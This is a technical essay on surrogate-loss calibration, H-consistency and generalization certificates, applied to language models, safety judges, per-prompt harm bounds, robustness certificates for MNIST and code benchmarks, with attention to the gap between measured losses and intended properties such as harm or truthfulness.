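For example, let the score be w·x, with a single weight w. In 90% of cases x is 1 and the label is +1, and in the other 10% x is 20 and the label is −1. Any positive w gives a 10% error rate, and any negative w gives 90%. The expected hinge loss is lowest at w = −0.05, so perfect training on hinge loss produces a model that is wrong 90% of the time, although H contains models that are wrong only 10% of the time. Any other convex calibrated surrogate also gives a negative weight, because near w = 0 the rare inputs at 20 affect the slope more than twice as much as the common ones at 1.

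The calibration theorem still holds here. A function outside H could classify every example correctly with zero hinge loss, and the trained model's expected hinge loss is 0.945, so the theorem guarantees that the model's error rate is at most 94.5%.

H-consistency bounds take the set into account. Zhong (2025), in *Fundamental Novel Consistency Theory*, develops them on the ground that consistency over all functions is not relevant to training that searches a smaller set. They have the form

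R_01(f) − R*_01(H) + M_01(H) ≤ Γ( R_φ(f) − R*_φ(H) + M_φ(H) )

Here R*(H) is the lowest risk within H, and Γ is an increasing function with Γ(0) = 0 that corresponds to the inverse of ψ. The minimizability gap M(H) is R*(H) minus the average of the lowest losses achievable when a different member of H can be chosen for each input.

In the example, w = 1 gives zero hinge loss on the inputs at 1, and w = −0.05 gives zero hinge loss on the inputs at 20. M_φ(H) is therefore 0.945, and M_01(H) is 0.10. For the hinge loss, Γ(t) = t, so the trained model's error rate can be at most 84.5 percentage points above that of the best model in H. The actual difference is 80 points. The bound identifies the quantity that has to be small, which depends on H and the data. Longer training does not change that quantity, and the bound does not fix the training method.

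These bounds can also be much tighter than the older theorem's. Suppose the labels are certain and H contains a model that is always right, but no model in H can give a score beyond 0.5 in either direction. The perfect model has a hinge loss of 0.5 on every example, so the older theorem guarantees only that its error rate is at most 50%. No model in H has a lower average hinge loss, and both minimizability gaps are zero, so the H-consistency bound correctly gives an excess error of zero.

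Smooth surrogates such as logistic loss seemed permanently stuck with a worse rate than hinge loss. Zhong, with Anqi Mao and Mehryar Mohri, had shown that they share a square-root rate, meaning that Γ(t) grows like √t near zero, as it does for squared loss. Hinge loss has a linear rate, but its corner slows optimization. After T steps, its optimization error shrinks like 1/√T, compared with 1/T for smooth losses.

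*Linear-Core Surrogates* (Mohri and Zhong, 2026) combines the two advantages. Its losses are linear for margins between −1 and 1 and curve only outside that range, joining the linear part smoothly. Curvature near a margin of zero causes the square root, so these losses have Γ(t) = t. For two classes, the proof assumes that H can produce every real score at every input. The paper also extends the result to many classes and to structured outputs such as sequences of tags. On CIFAR-10 images with corrupted labels, its loss beat cross-entropy by 2.6%.

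### Surrogates that fail with unlimited models

A convex surrogate is calibrated exactly when it has a negative derivative at a margin of zero. Bartlett and colleagues give a convex surrogate that fails this test, equal to e^(−2α) when the margin α is negative and e^(−α) when it is positive. The curve always falls, but it has a kink at zero and so no derivative there. Whenever the probability of +1 lies between one third and two thirds, the expected loss is lowest at a score of exactly zero, whichever label is likelier. A model with the lowest possible surrogate risk can therefore err on nearly 67% of examples when about 33% is achievable.

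An uncalibrated surrogate may still be useful. Struminsky, Lacoste-Julien and Osokin (2018), in *Quantifying Learning Guarantees for Convex but Inconsistent Surrogates*, calculate how much such a loss guarantees. Minimizing it is guaranteed to reduce the excess error only to a certain level, but it may reach that level in fewer steps than a consistent surrogate would need. They note that a well-known multiclass support vector machine is inconsistent but often works well.

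The failure is more general when the target is adversarial. The adversarial 0–1 loss counts an error if any input within a distance ε of x gets the wrong label, which is also the kind of error that certificates of robustness within a distance rule out. The usual surrogate takes the largest value of φ within the same distance. Meunier, Ettedgui and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Consistency in Adversarial Classification*, prove that no convex φ is consistent with this target, meaning that surrogate risk can approach its minimum while adversarial error does not. Frank and Niles-Weed (2023), in *The Adversarial Consistency of Surrogate Risks for Binary Classification*, give the exact condition for continuous, non-negative losses that never increase with the margin and tend to zero. Such a loss is consistent for every source of examples if and only if some α satisfies

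(φ(α) + φ(−α)) / 2 < φ(0)

A convex curve cannot satisfy this, because its value at a midpoint is never above the average of its values at the two ends.

The counterexample has inputs spread evenly over a ball, with both labels equally likely everywhere, and an adversary who can move any input to any other. A constant prediction errs half the time, which is the best possible. A second model scores 1/n at the centre of the ball and −1/n elsewhere. The adversary can always move the input to a point where the score has the wrong sign, so this model errs every time. But all its scores are close to zero, so as n grows its surrogate risk approaches φ(0), the lowest value that a convex loss allows here. Training could therefore drive the surrogate risk to its minimum while the adversarial error stays at 100%.

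The ρ-margin loss, for example, passes this test. It is 1 for negative margins, falls linearly to 0 at a margin of ρ, and stays there. At α = ρ, the average of φ(α) and φ(−α) is one half, below φ(0) = 1. Frank and Niles-Weed prove a linear bound for this loss, but the loss is not convex, so it is harder to minimize.

Convex losses can still work for particular data. According to *Adversarial Consistency and the Uniqueness of the Adversarial Bayes Classifier* (Frank, 2024), when the inputs have a probability density, a convex loss calibrated for ordinary errors is adversarially consistent exactly when the best adversarial classifier is unique in a certain sense. For example, if two equally common classes have inputs that follow bell curves of equal width on a line, uniqueness fails once ε reaches half the distance between the means. If instead the classes lie more than 2ε apart, Frank shows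 that the excess adversarial error is at most the excess surrogate risk divided by φ(0), which equals 1 for hinge loss.

Researchers have made mistakes about this link. Bao, Scott and Sugiyama (2020) stated that a calibrated surrogate is always consistent. Awasthi, Frank and colleagues (2021) found a counterexample in *Calibration and Consistency of Adversarial Surrogate Losses*, and Bao and colleagues withdrew the statement in a corrigendum. Meunier and colleagues then objected that both groups had counted a score of exactly zero as an error for either label, a convention under which no convex loss would be consistent even without an adversary. Such disputes can be settled because both losses are defined precisely enough to show what happens at a single point.

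### Why no such theorem reaches harm or honesty

All these results compare two known functions of the same output and label. The calibration proof works out how much a wrong prediction adds to each loss and compares the two amounts. For a chatbot that should give no harmful replies, the designer can write down the training loss but not a function that measures harm. Whether a reply does harm can depend on who reads it and what they do next, and neither the output nor the recorded label contains that information. Without a function for harm, the designer can't compute ψ, check whether the surrogate is calibrated, or count errors on a sample instead. Honesty poses a similar problem, because a formula for it would have to include what the model represents as true as well as what it outputs.

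The theorem applies in full if designers replace harm with the reviewers' recorded verdict as the target. Suppose the lowest possible rate of disagreement with the verdicts is 4% and a model's excess hinge risk is 0.01. The model then disagrees with at most 5% of the verdicts. If 8% of the verdicts are wrong, as in the earlier example, its property risk can still be as high as 13%. Training until the excess hinge risk is zero would lower that limit only to 12%.

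## What certificates for language models measure

Researchers have computed certificates for language models using different measured losses. Some certificates bound how badly a model predicts the next piece of text, others how often a safety judge disagrees with a recorded verdict, and others how often a model's reply to one prompt triggers a harm detector. Someone who wants to know whether a model is truthful or safe still has to work out how the measured loss relates to those properties.

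### Certifying next-token prediction

A language model reads and writes tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Given the text so far, it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. In pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, it learns to give a high probability to the token that actually comes next. The loss is the negative base-2 logarithm of that probability, so it is 1 bit when the probability is one half and 10 bits when it is 1/1,024. Spreading the probability evenly over the roughly 50,000 tokens in the vocabulary of GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, gives a loss of 15.62 bits every time, so a bound above that is vacuous.

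This loss has no upper limit, because a model can give the actual next token a probability close to zero. The finite bound multiplies its complexity term by the range of the loss, so an unlimited loss would make it useless. Lotfi and colleagues therefore certify a slightly different model, which mixes the original predictions with an even spread over all V tokens:

p(token) = (1 − α) · p_original(token) + α/V

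No token now has a probability below α/V, so the loss never exceeds log₂(V/α). If α is 0.1, the loss lies between 0.15 and 18.94 bits. A larger α narrows that range but makes the predictions worse. The user can choose α after training because the bound includes it in the model's description.

The other obstacle was the model's size. The smallest GPT-2 has 124 million weights, and with whole documents as the examples, the sample was far too small relative to the length of the weights' description to give a useful bound. Lotfi and colleagues trained a heavily restricted version from scratch. It starts from random weights, which a decoder can regenerate from a seed. Training adjusts only a short list of numbers, which fixed random matrices expand into changes to the weights. The description stores little more than that list, coarsely rounded.

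The first non-vacuous generalization bounds for pretrained language models appeared in 2024. Under these bounds, the tested model's expected loss is at most 12.12 bits per token, its top guess is wrong for at most 96.4% of tokens, and the right token is missing from its top 100 guesses for at most 58.3%.

These numbers do not apply to GPT-2 as people used it. On held-out text, the certified, restricted model needed 10.53 bits per token, while a normally trained GPT-2 of the same size needed 4.35. The bound for the normal model was 70.76, which is vacuous. The restricted model often writes ungrammatical text. Lotfi and colleagues also trained models on text with the tokens of each sequence shuffled, and the bound on bits per token was still non-vacuous. A model can therefore beat 15.62 bits just by learning which words tend to occur together.

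In *Unlocking Tokens as Data Points for Generalization Bounds on Larger Language Models*, Lotfi, Kuang and colleagues (2024) obtained bounds for ordinary models by counting tokens instead of documents as data points. Tokens in a document depend on one another, so Hoeffding's inequality does not apply. But the difference between a token's loss and the loss expected given the preceding text averages zero, whatever that text was, and Azuma's inequality limits the sum of such differences without requiring independence. With a dataset of 1.2 trillion tokens, the bound can therefore be informative even if describing the model takes many billions of bits. The models need no special training, but their weights must be rounded to a few bits each.

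| Certified model | Sample counted in | Bits per token, at most | Wrong top guess, at most |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small, restricted in training | documents | 12.12 | 96.4% |
| GPT-2 small, rounded after training | tokens | 7.61 | 74.8% |
| LLaMA2-7B | tokens | 4.28 | 47.5% |
| LLaMA2-13B | tokens | 4.51 | 47.9% |
| LLaMA2-70B | tokens | 6.39 | 58.3% |

LLaMA2 is a family of models that Meta released in 2023, and the number in each name gives the weights in billions. Larger models in the family predict text better, but the largest has the worst certificate of the three because of its complexity term. At 2 bits per weight, the 70B model takes up about 140 billion bits, which adds roughly 20 percentage points to the bound on wrong top guesses. The 7B model's term adds about 6 points. Without these terms, the sample error is about 38% for the 70B model and 41% for the 7B model. Ranking these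 models by certificate would put them in the wrong order even for the task that the certificate measures.

Counting tokens also changes what the theorem bounds, which becomes the expected loss if someone redrew the next token after each context in the sample, averaged over those contexts. The bound doesn't cover new contexts, such as a question that a user types tomorrow. Lotfi and colleagues reply that many different tokens can follow most contexts, so a model cannot do well on redrawn tokens by memorizing. They also estimated this expected loss for GPT-2 models of several sizes and found a 97.9% correlation with accuracy on other tasks, though they used only a handful of models from one family. Their comparison with Markov chains, which predict each token from just the last few, is more convincing. The best chain had a bound of 10.5 bits, against 7.6 for GPT-2, so the certificate reflects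 more than short-range word patterns.

More recent work has reduced the complexity penalty. Lamb and colleagues found that the Brotli compressor produced files 5% to 17% smaller than gzip, which earlier certificates for language models had used. In their tests on judges, the bound they adopted was also about 1.5 percentage points tighter, on average, than the finite bound. Both improvements would carry over to next-token certificates, but they don't change what the loss measures.

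### Predicting text includes predicting its mistakes

Suppose that after a given context the next token has probabilities p in the source and the model assigns probabilities q. The expected loss is then

H(p) + KL(p‖q)

H(p) is the entropy of p, the expected loss of a model that knows the true frequencies, and KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, in bits. The divergence is zero only if q equals p, so the model with the lowest loss reproduces the source's frequencies exactly, including how often its writers are wrong.

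Suppose people in the source who write "cracking your knuckles causes" continue with "arthritis" 70% of the time and with something accurate the other 30%. A model that matches these frequencies has an expected loss of 0.88 bits and repeats the myth 70% of the time. A model that gives the accurate continuation 99% probability has an expected loss of 4.66 bits. Pretraining would push the second model towards the first.

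The difference would barely change the certificate. If one token in a thousand is of this kind, the truthful model's loss is higher by an average of 0.004 bits per token, less than 0.1% of LLaMA2-7B's certified 4.28 bits. Factual claims are a small part of what a model has to predict, and much of the rest is spelling, grammar and style.

In 2021, Lin, Hilton and Evans tested whether language models imitate human falsehoods, using *TruthfulQA*, a set of 817 questions, many of which people get wrong because of common misconceptions. The best model gave truthful answers to 58% of the questions, compared with 94% for people, and the largest models were generally the least truthful. The researchers had filtered part of the set to keep questions that one large model got wrong, which makes the trend with size look worse than it would on a neutral set. Still, a lower next-token loss did not make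 the models more truthful.

As with alignment, a good predictor may already contain the necessary knowledge, since it has to predict different endings for the sentence in a medical textbook and on a gossip forum. Further training could then get the model to use that knowledge. But the certificate covers the predictor, and further training can make the certified loss worse. Lotfi and colleagues found that the chat versions of LLaMA2, which Meta had adapted for dialogue, had looser certificates than the plain versions, even though this adaptation makes the model usable as an assistant. Lotfi and colleagues acknowledge that generalization bounds may fail to capture many facets of language models, such as biases.

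### The dispute over perplexity as a measure of ability

The same loss has recently entered a policy argument. On November 30, 2026, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman called on AI laboratories to agree on limits to how capable superintelligent systems may become, with safeguards in place before each increase (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*). In an essay eight days earlier, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had proposed perplexity as the unit for such a limit.

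Perplexity is 2 raised to the number of bits per token. A model with a loss of 1 bit has a perplexity of 2, as if it were always choosing between two equally likely tokens. LLaMA2-7B's certificate of 4.28 bits means a perplexity of at most about 19 on its own text. According to The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026), OpenAI has tracked perplexity since at least 2019. Since GPT-3.5, OpenAI has measured it on internal code kept out of training, after pretraining and before any later stage. The loss, which is the logarithm of perplexity, was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5. At about 0.76, models began to solve open problems in mathematics.

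Because the code is held out, a large enough test gives R_meas almost exactly, with no complexity term. Sampling error is therefore not the issue here. OpenAI and Anthropic disagree about the specification gap, where the intended property is ability.

Anthropic's Jared Kaplan replied on December 4 in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. The Rupture Brief highlights one comparison from the reply. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 have nearly the same loss, about 0.904, but score 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's internal capability index. The difference in capability arose after pretraining, when reinforcement learning rewarded outputs that scored well. Kaplan argues that if laboratories agreed to cap only pretraining, they would put more effort into reinforcement learning, which "may be a more dangerous path". Each laboratory also measures loss on its own code, so losses from different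 laboratories are not comparable. A company with repetitive, uniformly formatted code would report a lower loss for the same model.

The comparison between GPT-4o and o1 shows that pretraining loss does not determine ability, at least if Anthropic's index, itself an internal proxy, is roughly right. A limit on loss could still be useful alongside other limits. When laboratories changed their models mainly by pretraining them more, loss and ability probably moved together, as they did across the sizes of GPT-2. Limiting loss would also restrain one source of ability.

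Measuring the loss after the later stages of training would probably not solve the problem. The chat versions of LLaMA2 predicted ordinary text less well than the base versions, so a model could become more useful while appearing to be further from the limit. Anthropic's post also raises the possibility of outside evaluators working inside the laboratories, which would at least let someone test abilities directly.

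### What the certificate of a safety judge covers

Certificates for safety judges, also called guardrail models, seem much closer to what designers want, because a developer can use a judge to block unsafe responses. Lamb and colleagues certify five judges from two public families, Llama Guard 3 and Qwen3Guard, with 0.6 to 8 billion weights each.

They treat the public judge as part of the decoder, fixed before anyone sees the sample, so they have to describe only the adaptation to a particular dataset and not those billions of weights. The usual way to adapt a large model without retraining all its weights is low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which adds a product of two narrow matrices to each weight matrix. On BeaverTails, the largest of their datasets, describing a LoRA adaptation still takes 0.8 million to 28 million bits. Their most compact version, LoRA-GT, trains as little as one number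 per layer and rounds all the numbers with a single scale. For a judge with 32 layers, the numbers take 64 bits and the scale takes 16, so the whole adaptation takes 80 bits plus a little bookkeeping.

For the 300,567 examples of BeaverTails, the finite bound adds about 1 percentage point to the sample error at 80 bits and 96 points at 800,000 bits. The bound is therefore vacuous for standard LoRA on every dataset, with a certified error of 100%. The certified errors for LoRA-GT are as follows, with each range covering the five judges.

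| Dataset | Examples | Certified error, at most | Error on test data | When the label is "unsafe" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Egida | 792 | 36.0–39.5% | 14.3–20.4% | Most of five annotators call the response unsafe |
| OpenAI Moderation | 1,344 | 25.8–30.5% | 13.4–20.2% | The prompt has any of eight flags (there is no response) |
| Aegis 2.0 | 28,984 | 17.8–32.2% | 13.9–28.2% | The prompt or the response breaks the policy |
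| BeaverTails | 300,567 | 16.9–22.6% | 16.2–21.3% | The response fails in any of 14 categories of harm |

The BeaverTails certificates are close to the test errors, which is impressive for models of this size. But the certified judges are less accurate than the same judges trained with standard LoRA, which has no useful certificate. With standard LoRA, test errors were 14.0% to 14.6%.

The theorem refers to a "ground-truth evaluation function", which gives the correct verdict for every prompt and response. An appendix defines this function by each benchmark's human or expert labels. The specification gap is therefore zero by definition, and the theorem bounds only disagreement with the labels.

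The last column of the table shows the effect of this definition. Suppose someone asks how to steal from a shop and the model refuses to help. Under the Aegis rule, the exchange is unsafe if the annotators mark the prompt unsafe, whatever the response. Under the BeaverTails rule, it is safe because the refusal neutralizes the risk. A judge that was perfect on one dataset would be wrong about this exchange on the other, and both certificates could be valid. *CourtGuard* (2026), a study of judges that take their safety policy as an input, names this mismatch as a major reason verdicts under a common policy reversed BeaverTails labels.

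Lamb and colleagues state limitations concerning changes in the data and the size of the judges, which have at most 8 billion weights. They do not list the possibility that the labels are wrong. The restriction to unchanged data already matters a good deal for BeaverTails, because all its responses come from Alpaca-7B, a small research model from 2023.

An error rate also combines missed harm with false alarms. About 55% of the BeaverTails labels are "unsafe", so a judge with a total error of 16.9% would miss about 30% of the responses labeled "unsafe" if all its errors were misses. The certificate therefore doesn't guarantee that the judge catches at least 83% of harmful responses, even if every label is right.

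### How much annotator agreement says about the labels

To get from the certified error to an error about actual harm, the reader needs ρ, the share of labels that are wrong. *BeaverTails* (Ji, Liu and colleagues, 2023) does not report ρ, which could not be measured without a set of trusted verdicts. It does report that annotators agreed on the safe-or-unsafe label 81.68% of the time.

The dataset's 333,963 annotations cover only 99,734 different question-answer pairs, built from 16,851 prompts. More than 70 crowdworkers labelled the pairs, and each pair received about 3.3 annotations from different people. Lamb and colleagues use exactly 333,963 rows for certification and testing combined, so their sample counts the same pair several times. This conflicts with two premises of their theorem. Repeated pairs are not independent examples, and no single correct-verdict function could have produced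 both labels where annotators disagreed about a pair.

The first problem is tolerable. Counting only distinct pairs would raise the complexity term for an 80-bit adaptation from 1 point to about 1.7, and counting only distinct prompts would raise it to about 4. Someone could also treat the rows as random draws from a fixed collection, but then the certificate would apply to the rest of BeaverTails and not to new conversations.

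For each pair, let m be the share of annotators who would give the less common verdict. Two random annotators then disagree with probability 2m(1 − m). If the agreement rate is for two random annotators, this probability averages 18.32% across pairs. The average of m then lies between 10.2%, if m is the same for every pair, and 18.3%, if annotators are unanimous about some pairs and evenly split on the rest.

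No judge can predict which annotator produced a given label, so the best possible judge errs on an average share m of the labels, between 10.2% and 18.3%. The judges with standard LoRA, at about 14%, fall inside this range, so they may already predict a single annotator's labels about as well as any judge could. Much of the certified error would then come from disagreement among annotators, which a better judge could not remove.

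The same calculation gives a minimum for ρ. If every pair has a correct verdict, each disagreement includes at least as many wrong labels as the minority gave, so at least 10.2% of the labels are wrong. But agreement gives no useful maximum, because annotators can share a mistake. For example, they might all miss a dangerous drug dose in a fluent medical answer. Ji and colleagues note that their annotators have similar cultural backgrounds, which may narrow the range of views in the data. Using the 18.3% disagreement rate as ρ therefore requires an assumption about shared mistakes that the rate cannot support.

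By the label-disagreement inequality, the property risk is at most the certified error plus ρ. For the best and worst BeaverTails certificates this gives:

| Assumed share of wrong labels | Limit on property risk, best certificate (16.9%) | Limit on property risk, worst certificate (22.6%) |
|---|---|---|
| 10.2% (the minimum) | 27.1% | 32.8% |
| 18.3% | 35.2% | 40.9% |
| 30% | 46.9% | 52.6% |

For comparison, a judge that called everything unsafe would disagree with 44.6% of the labels. If the annotators instead err independently and with the same probability on every pair, then ρ is exactly 10.2%, and the earlier formula for random errors reduces the 16.9% to 8.4%. That assumption is hard to believe, since some questions are obviously harder to judge than others.

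*CourtGuard* instead reads the agreement figure as a sign that many of the cases are inherently borderline. That is plausible for categories such as "controversial topics". If it is right, some pairs have no correct verdict, and ρ is undefined until designers decide whose judgment counts. They might choose a majority of ordinary users or a panel of specialists, and the same judge could have a different property risk under each.

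The figure may not carry over to newer systems either. Ji and colleagues compared human labels with those of two automated judges and found the most disagreement on replies from poorly aligned models such as Alpaca-7B, and much less on replies from better aligned ones. The labels on a current model's replies might be more consistent, but that would not show that they were correct.

### The probability of a flagged reply to one prompt

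Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues (2026), in *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models*, certify the model that writes the replies. They fix a prompt, a maximum length and the sampling settings. The model can still answer the same prompt in many ways, because it draws each token at random from its predicted probabilities. An oracle, which may be a list of banned words, a trained classifier or a human moderator, marks each reply as harmful or harmless, and the method uses only these labels. The method bounds p, the probability that the oracle marks a reply to this prompt as harmful.

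The upper limit comes from ordinary sampling. The user generates n replies, counts how many the oracle flags and computes a Clopper–Pearson interval, a standard interval for an unknown proportion. If the oracle flags none, the 95% interval runs from zero to

1 − 0.025^(1/n)

With 100 replies, the upper limit is 3.6%. To show that p is at most one in a million, the user needs about 3.7 million replies with no flags.

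The lower limit needs no sampling theory. The model's own probabilities are known, so anyone can calculate exactly how likely it is to produce a particular reply. The probabilities of any set of different flagged replies add up to at most p. This limit holds with certainty, however the user found the replies. (The oracle has to treat a reply as harmful from the moment its opening words are, whatever follows.)

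Nazeri and colleagues asked Llama 3.2 3B Instruct, a small Meta model, for the ingredients of an explosive. The oracle that flagged replies was a list of three chemical names. With a total of 1,000 generated tokens, sampling found no flagged replies and gave an upper limit of 5.2% on p, the probability of a flagged reply. The lower limit, which holds with certainty, was about one in 2.4 million, so p remains uncertain by a factor of more than 100,000. Lowering the temperature, which controls how random the model's choices are, from 1.0 to 0.2 reduced the lower limit to less than one in a quintillion, so a certificate for one temperature does not apply to another.

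A limit that holds with certainty can also be much looser than a statistical one. When Nazeri and colleagues asked the larger Llama 3.1 8B Instruct for ways to rob a bank, the oracle flagged 8.6% of the sampled replies in one run. The 95% interval was 2.4% to 20.7%, while the certain lower limit was about four in a billion. The statistical interval is far more informative for behaviour that common, but the certain limit is useful when flagged replies are too rare for sampling to find.

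A limit for one prompt does not cover the same request in different words. Nazeri and colleagues plan to extend the method to distributions of prompts. For now, someone could use the union bound to certify 1,000 prompts at once. This would take nearly three times as many replies per prompt, and any other prompt would still have no guarantee.

Most of Nazeri and colleagues' oracles are short word lists, which can flag harmless replies and miss harmful ones. One flagged reply about explosives lists the explosive itself, under another name, as the first ingredient. The oracle for a question about hacking a neighbour's Wi-Fi flags the names of three software tools, so it would also flag a refusal that mentioned one of them. A working set of instructions that used none of the listed words would pass. The lower limit therefore proves only that the model can produce a listed word, although Nazeri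 and colleagues conclude from the flagged replies that the model "cannot be certified for safety".

The oracle's errors matter more as the certified probability gets smaller, because the probability of a harmful reply is at most p plus the probability that the oracle misses one. If the oracle misses harm in one reply in a thousand, about 0.1% of replies could still be harmful even after it finds no harm in 3.7 million. A careful human reader would presumably miss less harm than a list of three words would, but a person who reads 1,000 replies and finds nothing wrong can certify only that p is below 0.37%.

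## Formal definitions that miss the property

A list of three banned words is a crude stand-in for harm, but the exact definitions used in image recognition and software also leave a specification gap, because they omit part of what the designers want. Researchers call an image classifier robust if its answer stays the same under every small change to the image, and they can prove that a network has this property. Programmers write test suites, and any computer can check whether a program passes.

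### What "certified at radius 0.4" means

An adversarial example is an input deliberately altered to make a model give a wrong answer. The best-known kind is a photograph with changes that are too faint for a person to notice but make the model name a different object. To rule out all such changes at once, researchers need to define a small change, and they usually do so with a norm, a formula for the size of a change. Under the maximum norm, written ℓ∞, the size is the largest change to any single pixel. If brightness runs from 0 (black) to 1 (white), the norm ball of radius 0.4 around an image contains every image that differs from it by at most 0.4 at each pixel.

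A model is robust at an image x with label y if it predicts y for every image in the ball, and the measured loss is the adversarial 0–1 loss described earlier. A proof can cover every image in the ball, which is too many to test. One common method starts with the range of values each pixel can take and calculates, for every unit in the network, a range guaranteed to contain all the unit's possible values. If the bottom of the range for the correct digit's score is above the top of the range for every other digit's score, no permitted change to the image can alter the prediction.

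In 2019, Zhang, Chen and colleagues certified a classifier of MNIST digits at radius 0.4. They proved that, for at least 87% of the test images, the classifier gives the recorded label to every image in the ball of that radius around the test image. Within each ball the guarantee is certain, so it is stronger than a statistical certificate. The bound for a model fixed before the sample extends the result to new digits. With MNIST's 10,000 test images, it adds only 1.2 percentage points to the remaining 13%, so R_meas is at most 14.2% at 95% confidence.

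### Small changes that turn one digit into another

The definition assumes that a change within the radius never alters the correct answer. In *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020) looked for counterexamples by trying to alter images so that people would read a different digit but the model's answer would not change.

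They drew 100 random images from the MNIST test set. For each one, a program rotated, shifted, sheared and resized training images of other digits to find a close match, then moved every pixel of the test image towards that match as far as the radius allowed. One of the researchers also altered 50 random test images by hand, using an image editor that enforced the limit.

Forty people then each labelled 100 images, half of which were unaltered. An alteration counted as successful if at least 70% of the labellers agreed on a digit other than the original label. Careless labelling cannot explain the results, because all the labellers agreed on 98 of 100 unaltered images, and over 90% agreed on each of the other two.

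| How the images were altered | Radius | Share that people read as a new digit |
|---|---|---|
| By program | 0.3 | 21% |
| By hand | 0.3 | 26% |
| By program | 0.4 | 37% |
| By hand | 0.4 | 88% |

At radius 0.4, the certified classifier kept the original label on 96% of the program's images, in line with its certificate. But it agreed with the human labellers on only 63% of them (the paper's introduction gives 60%), and on 12% of the images altered by hand, where guessing among ten digits would be right 10% of the time. Tramèr and colleagues accept that the proof is correct but conclude that the classifier does not have 87% robust accuracy.

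Like the tight certificate on wrongly labelled replies, this one implies errors. If, for 88% of digits, some image in the ball looks like a different digit to people, then a model that is robust on 87% must label some image in the ball differently from people for at least 75% of digits. The 88% figure comes from only 50 images, and its 95% interval runs from about 76% to 95%, but even the lower end implies such errors for about 63% of digits.

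Other models showed the same trade-off. The next table shows how well three of them resisted ordinary attacks and how often they agreed with people about the digits the program had changed, both at radius 0.3.

| Model | Original label kept under ordinary attack | Agreement with people on changed digits |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 0% | 33% |
| Binary-ABS, which first rounds pixels to black or white | 77% | 0% |
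| Network trained on attacked images | 92% | 0% |

The percentages in the last column are based on the 21 images that people read as new digits, so their exact values mean little. But at both radii, every robust model that Tramèr and colleagues tested matched people's labels less often than the ordinary network did.

*Exploiting Excessive Invariance Caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness* (Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues, 2019) points out that rounding each pixel of an MNIST image at 0.5 removes most changes to the image, because nearly all the pixels start close to black or white. A classifier that works on the rounded image is therefore highly robust. But rounding also removes a new stroke with a brightness of 0.4, even though a person can see the stroke and may now read a 1 as a 4.

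Ordinary test data would not expose the problem, since MNIST digits are centred, straightened and nearly black and white. Tramèr and colleagues suspect that even an infinite collection of these digits might not include images like their altered ones. Clean data can also contain robust clues that have little to do with how people read digits. In MNIST, for example, the number of bright pixels predicts the digit 8 fairly well.

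A simplified version of their mathematical model shows how much certified accuracy can differ from robustness measured against the true class. Each example consists of two numbers. The first, x₁, is either +½ or −½, and its sign is the true class. The second, x₂, is either +1 or −1 and has the same sign as x₁ in 99% of the collected data. A classifier that uses only the sign of x₂ is right 99% of the time, and no change smaller than 1 can alter its answer, so its certified accuracy at radius 0.99 is 99%. But a change slightly larger than ½ can reverse the sign of x₁, which changes the true class but not the classifier's answer. Every example therefore has an input within the radius on which the classifier is wrong, so its accuracy is 0% if robustness means giving the true class for every input within the radius.

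### Why a better distance is hard to find

Pixel distances are a poor guide to what people see. Tramèr and colleagues made two altered versions of a photograph of a goldfinch, one with the bird replaced by a pineapple and one with random noise added. Both are the same Euclidean distance from the original, but the pineapple is obvious and the noise is barely visible. Conversely, shifting a digit sideways by one pixel turns some black pixels white, which is the largest possible change under the maximum norm, but people would still read the same digit.

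Tramèr and colleagues call a distance aligned with human judgement if, for every image, all images of the same class are closer to it than any image of another class. They prove that constructing such a distance is as hard as solving the classification task (Lemma 4).

Suppose someone has an aligned distance for digits and stores one labelled image of each digit. A new image of a 3 must be closer to the stored 3 than to any of the other nine images, so the label of the nearest stored image is always correct. Ten labelled images would therefore be enough for a perfect classifier. Conversely, a perfect classifier provides an aligned distance, which is 0 for two images of the same class and 1 for two images of different classes.

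The lemma rules out an easy way to find a perfect distance, but a certificate only needs a radius too small for any permitted change to alter the correct label. Tramèr and colleagues write ε*(x) for the size of the smallest change that alters the correct label of x. Any radius below ε*(x) is safe at x, even under a crude distance. However, ε*(x) varies from image to image and depends on what people see, so designers have to measure it or argue for a cautious lower limit.

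A smaller radius is therefore a reasonable response to the experiment. At radius 0.5, a uniformly grey image lies in every ball. The model can give that image only one label, so no classifier can be robust on more than about 11% of the test images, the share of the most common digit. At 0.3, people still read about a quarter of the hand-altered images as new digits. A much smaller radius would probably avoid such cases, but the certificate would then cover fewer harmless changes. Even networks trained for radii below 0.1 were worse than an ordinary network at recognizing the changed digits, which lay well outside those radii.

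The altered images were chosen to be difficult, so the 12% agreement does not estimate how often the classifier would misread ordinary mail. But the certificate is supposed to protect against an attacker who also looks for difficult images. A postal service that doesn't expect attackers can certify the ordinary error rate instead.

Tramèr and colleagues chose MNIST, a simple dataset, because no other image task had models with strong robustness at large radii. They did not repeat the labelling experiment on photographs, but they cite defences for CIFAR-10 that aimed for a radius of 32/255 (about 0.13) and earlier work showing that changes of this size can turn one class of object into another. The experiment therefore gives a reason to check the radius on photographs, but it does not show how often certificates for photographs would be misleading.

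Data augmentation, or training on altered copies of the data, helped somewhat. Tramèr and colleagues rotated and shifted the digits slightly before adding the worst noise they could find within the radius. Networks trained this way agreed with people more often on the changed digits, but those trained for large radii still did worse than an ordinary network. Frank's later results on adversarial surrogates take the radius ε as given, so they can help designers find a model that meets the definition but can't help them choose the right radius.

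### Code that passes its tests

A test suite runs a program on chosen inputs and checks the results. SWE-bench Verified, a widely used benchmark, contains 500 problems from open-source software projects. For each problem, a model writes a patch, a set of changes to the code, and the patch counts as correct if it passes the tests written for the original human solution. When a project's maintainers decide whether to merge a patch into the official code, they also consider whether other people will be able to read, check and change the code later.

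*Research Update* (2025), from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, compared whether patches passed tests with whether they were fit to merge, using 18 tasks from two large software projects. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an Anthropic model from early 2025, attempted the tasks without seeing the tests. Its patches passed 38% of the time (±19 percentage points). METR staff then reviewed 15 patches by hand and found none that a maintainer could merge as is.

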